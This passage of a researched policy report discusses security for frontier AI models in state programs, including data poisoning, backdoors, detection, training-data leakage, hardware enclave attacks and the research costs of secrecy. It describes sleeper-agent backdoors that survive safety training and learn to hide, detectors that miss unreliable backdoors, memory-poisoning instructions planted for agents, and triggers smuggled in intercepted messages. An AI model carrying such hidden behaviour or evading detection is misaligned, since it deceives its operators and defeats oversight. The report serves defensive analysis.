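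The fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to a state program. An outsider can't add to a set of classified reports by publishing a web page, but an insider could slip in tampered reports, and the agency couldn't make the set safe by adding more genuine ones. Labs also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and hackers have already breached such contractors.

Human reviewers would be unlikely to find any of the 250 poisoned documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set in the experiment would hold about 155 million documents. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Screening therefore has to rely on software, as the draft SL5 standard requires.

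Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It adds that the main difficulty for attackers was always getting any documents into a training set, rather than writing enough of them. That may be easier with public data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a widely used training set, roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight models.

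### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Backdoors often survive the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, according to the best-known experiment on the question. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code normally and to insert security flaws when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models against inputs meant to provoke it taught them to recognize the real cue more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

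The backdoors in the study by Hubinger's team were more persistent in larger models, which is worrying because the most useful models are large. But as Souly and colleagues point out, the team did not plant them during pretraining, so the study doesn't show how long a backdoor from a poisoned web page would last.

The evidence on whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later training is mixed. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which gibberish backdoors survived two common types of later training. The models in that study had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones had trained on less data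 than is normal for their size.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training that labs do before release. The figure of 250 documents is therefore an estimate of what it takes to corrupt a freshly pretrained model, and corrupting a finished product might take more. An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model might weaken a backdoor by accident, but counting on this would be unwise.

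### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A government that receives finished weights usually can't inspect the data behind them. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI program for this situation, and teams from universities and companies spent several years building detectors that examine the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

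The first, weight analysis, checks the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models to compare. The second, trigger inversion, works backward to reconstruct an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

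The program scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time.

The testers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve is a small sample, and the detectors had done better in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median drop was less than 0.05. Still, a spy might well accept an unreliable backdoor in a model that thousands of people use every day. A backdoor that worked one time in ten would have about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰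 ≈ 0.88).

Another TrojAI experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Across 40 models, the median score was 0.993. When the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average fell to 0.865. The experiment shows that backdoors leave a detectable trace inside a model. However, researchers had to know the trigger to train the probes, so the method doesn't give an agency a way to find a backdoor it knows nothing about.

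False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. One reason is that clean models also learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. A detector may therefore flag a real weakness that nobody planted, and the agency would have to decide whether it was sabotage or an accident of training.

High scores in other studies also need careful interpretation. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a detector that watches a model's answers for unusual changes in meaning. All of the detector's errors were therefore triggered answers it missed, and if half the test answers came from triggered prompts, it missed 15% of them. The test also used only one backdoored model.

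False-alarm rates can rise sharply when researchers test detectors on ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks. The original false-positive rate for a detector of these attacks came only from sessions that included an attack. The detector raised an alarm in 39.3% of 4,360 harmless sessions, often enough that security staff would soon ignore it.

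| Test | Detection | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, reliable backdoors | 1.0 for the best detectors of four teams | A persistent problem across the program | Models of at most about 7 billion weights |
| TrojAI, less reliable backdoors | Close to guessing in the worst case | No separate rate | 12 models |
| Monitoring answers for changes in meaning | 92.5% accuracy | None | One backdoored model |
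| Checking an agent's memory | Not measured on harmless sessions | 39.3% of 4,360 sessions | Does not examine weights or training data |

The TrojAI program didn't cover reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis", because testers can't search all possible text and an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. They also say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. An agency that found one in a fine-tuned model might have to retrain from an earlier copy, which would help only if the agency knew when the poisoning happened.

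### How much of its training data a model reveals

A language model memorizes a passage when it can reproduce the text, not just use what it learned from it. Researchers often test for this by giving the model the opening words of a training passage. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines the passage as memorized if the model continues with exactly the original words. The memorization rate is the percentage of training examples that meet this definition.

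Memorization increases with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data, according to earlier studies summarized in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Researchers have reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from open models. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that even commercial models can repeat training text nearly word for word.

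How much fine-tuning data a model reveals depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that change the model's weights with methods that train only a kind of prompt. When fine-tuning changed the weights, larger models memorized significantly more than smaller ones. The prompt-based methods leaked less at every model size and still performed competitively.

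LoRA is a common, inexpensive way to fine-tune a model by training an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models tuned this way were highly resistant to attempts to extract their training data, even under a looser definition of memorization. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorization rose with the adapter's rank, which roughly determines its size, and then leveled off. These results support keeping an agency's secrets in a small adapter, but they don't show that the adapter is safe to declassify.

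An agency has no single leakage rate it could apply to its own model, but even a low rate could be unacceptable. A model that memorized 0.1% of 100,000 intelligence reports could repeat 100 of them, and one might identify an informant.

Most of these tests also measure only verbatim copying, which is what concerns a publisher. An agency has to worry about paraphrases too, because a spy needs only the fact, and an exact-match test counts a perfect paraphrase as no leak. The tests can overstate memorization as well, if the prompt contains strong hints.

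The study of fine-tuning methods used a different test, called membership inference, which estimates whether a particular document was in the training data. This is a modest privacy problem for ordinary text but could be disastrous for intelligence. If an agency fine-tuned a model on intercepted messages, the government that sent them would already have the originals and wouldn't need the model to reveal any text. Confirming that one message was in the training data would be enough to warn that government that someone was reading the channel.

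A model's refusal to repeat secrets would be weak protection if a spy stole its weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles. The model had memorized the articles in earlier training, and the fine-tuning only made it more willing to repeat them. A thief with a full copy of a military model could use the same method to extract secrets from its training data.

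The agency also can't avoid the problem by training the model so lightly that it retains nothing from the secret reports, because the purpose of fine-tuning is for the model to learn from them. Some of what makes the model useful to an analyst would also help someone who stole it.

### What confidential computing protects against

Ordinary encryption stops protecting a file once a computer decrypts it for use. Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, is meant to protect data during use. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the processor runs the model in an isolated area with encrypted memory, and limits on input and output make it harder for data to leak. The hardware also uses attestation to give a remote user cryptographic proof that the expected code is running in a protected environment.

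The guarantee depends on who has physical access to the machine. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's version of the technology is meant to work even if the cloud company's software is malicious, but it assumes that whoever houses the running machine won't attack the hardware. In most clouds, the same company runs the software and houses the machine, so customers still have to trust it not to attack the hardware.

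In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a physical attack that broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's latest server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from the processors and used them to forge attestations. They could also run an AI workload with no protection while it passed Nvidia's check. The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system and brief physical access.

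Two other attacks had appeared shortly before but worked only on machines with an older type of memory. All three exploited a weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. Early versions for personal computers used stronger encryption but covered only a small amount of memory. Chip makers gave up some resistance to physical attack so that servers could protect much more memory with little loss of speed, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

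The companies mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that physical controls reduce the risk. Intel told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning the systems. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't repair the encryption in current processors.

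The companies' technical documents support this defense better than their marketing does. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had described such hardware as including "protections against physical attacks". Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that the technology is supposed to withstand physical access. That criticism is fair for a customer who rents machines in an unknown building, but it has less force for a lab or agency that guards its own data center, where an attacker would first have to get past the guards. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also describes closely guarded data centers as more resistant, but notes that a complete fix needs new hardware.

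Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory using only software it controlled. Guards don't help against such an attack because it needs no physical access. AMD treats such flaws as its responsibility, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixes it has released or scheduled.

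The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers another attack on Intel and AMD chips. The Hacker News also describes two attacks on AMD chips, Mior and Skyfall, that require control of the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Fixes can take a long time to reach customers. AMD dated its first fixes August 12 but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in November and December, and an air-gapped site might wait longer.

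The boundary between physical and software attacks is sometimes unclear. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) credited the researcher Muyan Shen with reporting a flaw that AMD says requires physical access to exploit. AMD fixed it anyway as an extra precaution. Three months earlier, Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) had described a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an AMD server chip. If both documents describe the same flaw, AMD and the two researchers disagree about whether exploiting it requires physical access.

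Outsiders have trouble checking the chips that matter most for AI. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's chip security system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A lab or agency that uses it is therefore trusting Nvidia's engineering as well as its own security.

### From test models to classified networks

No public experiment appears to have tested poisoning, leakage or backdoor detection on a classified model. The hardware results probably apply best to classified systems, because the researchers attacked the same commercial chips that data centers use. A secure facility differs mainly in who can reach the machine. The people most likely to exploit these weaknesses there would be repair technicians, corrupt administrators and anyone who could tamper with a server before delivery. Escorts and two-person rules would help against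 the technicians and administrators.

The poisoning results are harder to extend to frontier models. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on about 57 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues had in their largest training set. If 250 documents were still enough, poisoned text would make up one token in 35 million, and nobody has publicly shown that a model would learn from so small a share. But the number of documents needed did not rise when the amount of clean data grew twentyfold. Even if a frontier model needed 2,500 documents, ten times as many, a state could easily write them.

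Other differences from the experiments could make a real attack harder or easier. The researchers put poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get past a lab's filters, which might catch gibberish. A state could design less obvious documents, but it would also want a more complicated behavior, such as making a model overlook one country's submarines, and that might take many more examples. The detection scores probably overstate how well detection would work in classified use, since most of the test triggers were simpler than those a capable state might choose.

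An air gap limits what a backdoor can do, because a model with no outside connection can't send secrets to a foreign server. But a model that someone poisoned before it arrived stays poisoned, and it could still give wrong answers or stop working.

The attacker would also have to get the trigger to the model. A foreign government could do this even if the model ran on an intelligence agency's isolated network, by putting the trigger in a message that it expected the agency to intercept. Intelligence agencies collect foreign documents and messages for analysts, and now models, to read.

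## What interviews and past secret programs show about the cost to research

Apparently nobody has publicly measured how much strict security slows AI research. The people who plan lab security rely on insiders' accounts and on comparisons with older secret projects, especially the Manhattan Project. Two disputes in late 2026 added some evidence from working labs.

### Who the interviewers asked

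*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), draws on 17 interviews held between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The researchers asked industry and security experts which measures in RAND's security levels were hardest to put in place, and whether security had ever conflicted with a model's performance or accessibility.

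Those are the right questions, but relatively few of the people interviewed worked at an AI lab at the time. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was arriving. Mitch and colleagues used the answers mainly to work out where the government could help, for example by vetting staff or staging practice attacks, and did not rank the controls by difficulty. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much research on the dangers of AI, though RAND's donors have no say over its findings.

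IAPS consulted 21 experts in cybersecurity and hardware for its study of AI data centers. They probably know more about the cost of building a secure facility than about how researchers would work inside one. IAPS argues that designing security features into a data center is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. Asher Brass Gershovich, one of the study's two authors, also helped write RAND's study of algorithmic secrets, so the two organizations' findings aren't fully independent.

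The largest set of interviews is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spoke to more than 100 specialists over 12 months, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, former state hackers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. Most of the people they quote are unnamed, and the published version has long redactions. Harris and Harris wrote it as a guide to a possible government-backed superintelligence project and offer private briefings on some of their proposals, so they have an interest in the government taking the threat seriously.

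Harris and Harris want much stricter security than labs have now, which makes their concession that it would "probably reduce development velocity", most of all inside the labs, more believable. They don't estimate by how much.

### Clearances and foreign researchers

The wait for a clearance is the easiest burden on research to quantify. According to government figures from early 2025, a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. A researcher who stayed at a lab for two years would spend a third of that time waiting, unless the lab could find less sensitive work for them. Mitch and colleagues warn that the agency responsible already has a substantial backlog, which an influx of AI researchers could worsen.

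The wait may not produce very good information either. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that investigators don't use some sources, even unclassified ones. An expert on background checks added that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed once the person moves across the country.

A bigger problem is that formal clearances require US citizenship. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but data from the think tank MacroPolo make it plausible. MacroPolo studied top researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, about 38% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States.

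Neither figure gives the share of researchers whom a citizens-only rule would exclude, because many people who were born or educated abroad have since become citizens. Labs know their employees' citizenship but don't publish the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule would remove a tenth of a research team or half of it.

Mitch and colleagues describe two ways around the citizenship rule. The government could run part of a normal background investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, and leave the decision to the lab. This might cover foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority. Alternatively, labs could submit names to be checked against security databases and receive a simple pass or fail. Chemical plants once used a similar process, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

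Database checks can also flag the wrong people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, two of whom are spies, and uses a check that catches half of all spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would catch one spy, miss the other, and flag about 50 innocent people. If the lab then took all the flagged researchers off sensitive work, it would lose about a twentieth of its researchers from that work to stop one spy.

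The burden would probably fall most heavily on researchers with family in China. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese agencies pressure people abroad through their relatives and property in China. The threat may be real, but a lab that treated family ties as evidence of disloyalty would turn away many people who had done nothing wrong. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and they propose expanding a program that lets US national laboratories give foreign experts limited access.

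### Access, experiments, tools and publication

Numbers are harder to find for the daily work of a lab. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together made it possible to copy out the company's most valuable weights undetected. The researcher said managers and security staff knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. Harris and Harris blame a preference for speed over security. If they are right, managers thought fixing the flaws would slow work too much to be worthwhile, but one person's account can't show whether the managers had worked out how long the delay would be.

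The best figures on experiments come from OpenAI's response to its containment failures in 2026. The company paused some of its training twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. If OpenAI monitored everything on a cluster of fixed size, monitoring would use about 17% of the computing power (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17).

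These burdens came from keeping models contained, so they may be a poor guide to how much keeping spies out would hinder research. Some of the draft SL5 standard's rules, such as the ban on interactive coding near protected weights, could slow researchers in ways that OpenAI's changes did not.

According to Harris and Harris, frontier labs also owe much of their speed to open-source software that isn't secure. Replacing all of it would be a huge job, but some protections would take little effort. The tampered versions of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach were available for only a few hours. A lab that waited a week before installing any update except urgent security fixes would have avoided the tampered versions, and its researchers might hardly have noticed the delay.

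Publication has already slowed at one large lab for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo doesn't slow DeepMind's own researchers much, since they can read each other's work, but outsiders have to wait for results they could build on. If every leading lab did the same, each would lose some of the ideas it now gets from the others.

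Harris and Harris suggest that better tools could reduce many of these burdens. They want private companies, perhaps with government subsidies, to build software that makes high-security research more convenient, and they think prototypes could be working within 12 months. That seems possible for some tasks, such as getting approval for an experiment, but software would do little for a researcher who can't get a clearance.

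### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, insisted on strict compartmentalization. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium without knowing what it was for. In his memoir, Groves called the practice "the very heart of security". He also thought it made the project more efficient by making people "stick to their knitting".

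Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the scientists to talk freely because designing a bomb involved nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives, and a discovery in one field could upset plans in another. From 1943, scientific staff with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium where groups described their progress and problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it.

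Groves in effect put the laboratory's scientists in one large compartment instead of many small ones, and he kept strict controls around the laboratory as a whole. Guards watched the fences, censors read the mail, and scientists needed permission to discuss their work with most other project sites. Many technicians and support workers inside the laboratory still didn't know what it was making.

The open discussion probably helped in the summer of 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the planned gun-type bomb. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion, a design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. Scientists who knew only their own part of the old design would have found it harder to switch.

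The closest thing to a measurement is an account by the physicist Richard Feynman, who supervised some of the implosion calculations. Young soldiers ran the calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, until Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. He recalled that the team had solved three problems in nine months before they were told, and then solved nine in three months, which is nine times the rate.

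Feynman told this story about 30 years later, and the soldiers' knowledge of the project changed along with their hours and methods. They started working at night and improved how they did the calculations. He thought they did so because they understood why the work was important, which is plausible, but a team that has already solved three problems should also be faster at the next nine. The story is good evidence that secrecy can waste people's abilities, but not that introducing compartments would make a lab nine times slower.

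Secrecy also caused a safety problem at Oak Ridge. Feynman recalled that officials, for security reasons, had not told the workers storing enriched uranium there that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and the Army then had to let the staff learn some of the physics so they could work safely.

Historians have not agreed on how much compartmentalization delayed the project. The physicist Leo Szilard blamed it for serious delays, but he was one of Groves's fiercest opponents, and Groves had his own reasons to defend the policy. The historians Stanley Goldberg and Robert Norris both describe it as a way for Groves to control the project as well as protect it. If he used it partly for management, some of the delay and some of the benefit had little to do with guarding against spies.

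The value of what spies took is somewhat clearer. The historian David Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Openness at Los Alamos accounted for only part of the time saved, since Klaus Fuchs learned much of what he passed on through his own job. Open discussion was probably the right choice for a country trying to finish a weapon during a war, but a worse one for keeping the weapon out of Soviet hands afterward.

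Strict security could hurt research more at AI labs than it did at Los Alamos. Los Alamos served one customer, sold no products, and could appeal to patriotism during a world war. A researcher today who dislikes the rules can move to a competitor. Harris and Harris think many of the best AI researchers would accept close surveillance at a remote site because they see their work as a calling. Nobody has tested this, and researchers who say they would go may change their minds when they see the site.

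In a less famous case, secrecy kept Britain from benefiting from its lead in public-key encryption. James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a form of it in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both ideas secret until 1997 and made little use of them. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and engineers later built much of the internet's security on them.

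### The weaknesses that AI found in encryption

A similar problem arose at the frontier labs in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

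VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the administration had been discussing the issue privately since the summer, and that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work. It was unclear whether all the labs did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research from companies that are responsible for their own security.

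According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further cryptography research confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that Anthropic reportedly paused in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. Wheatley also writes that the order came just before the NSA's public warning on December 2, but the order must have come earlier if it caused those pauses.

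The NSA was also considering stricter rules, according to a Reuters report that Wheatley summarizes. Researchers might need a US security clearance to continue this work, and the agency would get the first look at new code-breaking discoveries. Experts told Reuters that the clearance rule would probably shut out foreign staff, even from research they had written themselves.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They didn't mention a pause, but one source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated at having to stop and worried that Chinese labs could catch up.

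Three days later, the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", as Lotz reported. It said it was helping the labs defend themselves while advancing research that improves national security, and that its help would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

The denial and the press reports could both be accurate. The NSA might have asked for a pause in one narrow field and still believed that it wasn't slowing technology in general. But the pause would have slowed the researchers in that field. The NSA could have settled the matter by saying whether it had made the request.

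How much a pause could matter depends on how far behind other countries are. Some experts told Reuters that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about 90 days. If Anthropic stopped in October and hadn't resumed by December 6, it had lost 36 to 66 days by then, or roughly 40% to 70% of a lead that size. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the gap in cryptography is the same as the general gap and that Chinese labs were working on the same problems.

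Opinions differ on whether a pause would be worthwhile. VandeHei wrote that the handling of the episode seemed like "smart, proactive thinking". Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that restrictions could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because researchers who find flaws help others fix them.

A short pause seems reasonable while a few companies hold dangerous findings and everyone else is replacing vulnerable systems. The case for permanent restrictions is much weaker, because researchers in other countries don't need the NSA's permission. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Even if the NSA did the research itself, the public might not learn of a flaw that the agency preferred to exploit.

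### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

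The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

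The public hasn't seen enough of the messages or policies to judge who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still reveal more than the company allows, and a company can enforce a vague rule mainly against people who embarrass it.

Whatever happened, the dispute could make outside evaluation harder. An evaluator relies on employees to explain what a model can do and which tests are worth running. Cautious employees will say less if they don't know how much they may reveal, and the evaluator may then miss problems, including security problems. Records of how quickly the lab finished its experiments would not show this effect.

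There were similar complaints before 2026. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Rules against leaks protect secrets from spies, but they also make it easier for a lab to hide weak security from the officials who might help fix it.

### How someone could measure the slowdown

People can badly misjudge their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with the interviews. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but researchers who feel that a security rule has cut their speed in half could still be wrong by a similar margin, in either direction.

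A lab could run the same kind of test on its security rules by randomly assigning comparable experiments to a restricted or an ordinary environment, then comparing how long each took and how many succeeded. This would work for approval rules, limits on internet access and remote tools for using weights, but not as well for compartmentalization, which may do most of its harm by preventing conversations that would have led to new ideas. A lab might have to watch separate teams for years to detect that, and there are too few frontier labs for a good comparison.

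Compliance is also worth measuring, along with time. Researchers under pressure may find ways around a slow process, so a rule can appear to cause little delay because people aren't following it. Mitch and colleagues describe such workarounds in the government's approval program for cloud services, where delays in authorizing new providers led some federal agencies to use services that the program had not certified.

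## Arguments over applying defense security to frontier labs

Governments and labs have to decide how much defense security to adopt without good measurements of how much it would hinder research. The political scientist Arnold argues for adopting a lot of it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), an essay in War on the Rocks. Arnold compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs, and thinks the government is wrong to treat them as ordinary technology companies.

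Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy around weights and new algorithms. The riskiest models would run in government-audited data centers and be worked on only by cleared staff. A new classification system would make the models and the methods for building them state secrets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published in Just Security, similarly calls on Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

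The argument needs five premises:

1. Leading models matter to national security.
2. Rival states will try hard to take them.
3. Labs can't or won't stop those states on their own.
4. Defense practice would stop them.
5. The gain would exceed the cost.

Each premise can be true to different degrees, so someone might accept enough of the argument to support better protection for weights but not clearances and classification.

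### Whether the models matter and rivals want them

Governments' behavior supports the claim that leading models matter to national security. The NSA, for example, reportedly adopted Mythos even after the Pentagon labeled its maker a supply chain risk.

Mitch and colleagues question how serious the danger is. Past experience in nuclear and electric power shows what a private company's security failure can do to society, but AI has little such precedent. They note that Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed fears of grave harm from advanced AI as "preposterously ridiculous".

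A model can be worth protecting even if it doesn't threaten civilization, though. A rival that obtained a model with Mythos's hacking ability would have a useful weapon. But this argument justifies protecting only some models. Arnold's criteria for the riskiest tier include dual-use potential (usefulness for both civilian and military purposes), which nearly every frontier model has. Officials would need a much stricter threshold to keep the tier small.

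Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that hacking is one of many tools China uses to acquire American technology. China also buys data from commercial vendors and collects data in transit around the world.

A rival might still save its few top-priority operations for other targets if easier methods, such as distillation, work well enough. This choice could change quickly if one lab pulled well ahead or stopped selling access to its best model. Lohn's point also suggests that a lab that secures its weights should expect the same spies to target its employees and suppliers next.

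### Whether labs could stop a state on their own

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why labs will spend too little on security. A lab suffers only part of the harm when someone compromises its model. For example, a backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in a future war would not affect the lab's peacetime profits. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind if its competitors don't do the same.

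The best objection to applying defense security to frontier labs is that the labs have a lot to lose and the money and skill to protect it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that security and public trust also require collaboration with the government.

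A lab's commercial motive to protect its models is probably weakest against spies. A criminal who sold or published a stolen model would hurt the lab's business, but the lab might never lose a customer if an intelligence service used the model secretly.

The government's role also depends on whether labs are unable or unwilling to stop spies. It has to help them in the first case and compel them in the second. There is some evidence of both. Labs can't buy access to intelligence agencies' files on their job applicants. But a former OpenAI researcher says managers left serious flaws open for months, which, if true, is a problem the company could have fixed itself.

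In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to require model developers, and companies that run models, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would let a lab invest in security without falling behind its domestic rivals. It could also protect large labs from new competitors. Mitch and colleagues report that many small companies, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for defense contractors a significant barrier.

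### Whether defense practice would keep spies out

Arnold argues that strict security for AI would not be radical, because the United States already protects nuclear facilities and cyberweapons this strictly. Cyberweapons are an awkward example, since the CIA lost its hacking tools to an employee and the NSA apparently lost some of its own to the Shadow Brokers.

Nevo, who supports much stronger security, concedes that no existing facility or security plan would let a lab make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. A lab therefore can't solve the problem by moving into an existing Defense Department building. It would also bring its software, and Nevo writes that leading labs' code can run to billions of lines, any of which might contain a flaw.

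Supporters can reply that security with many known failures could still be much better than what labs have now. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of losing its best model to a state each year, and stricter security would cut that to 10%. The chance of getting through three years without a theft would rise from about 13% to 73%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside government knows the real ones.

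### What secrecy is worth when open models are close behind

Anyone can download an open model, so the value of stealing a closed one depends partly on how much better it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days later open models matched closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

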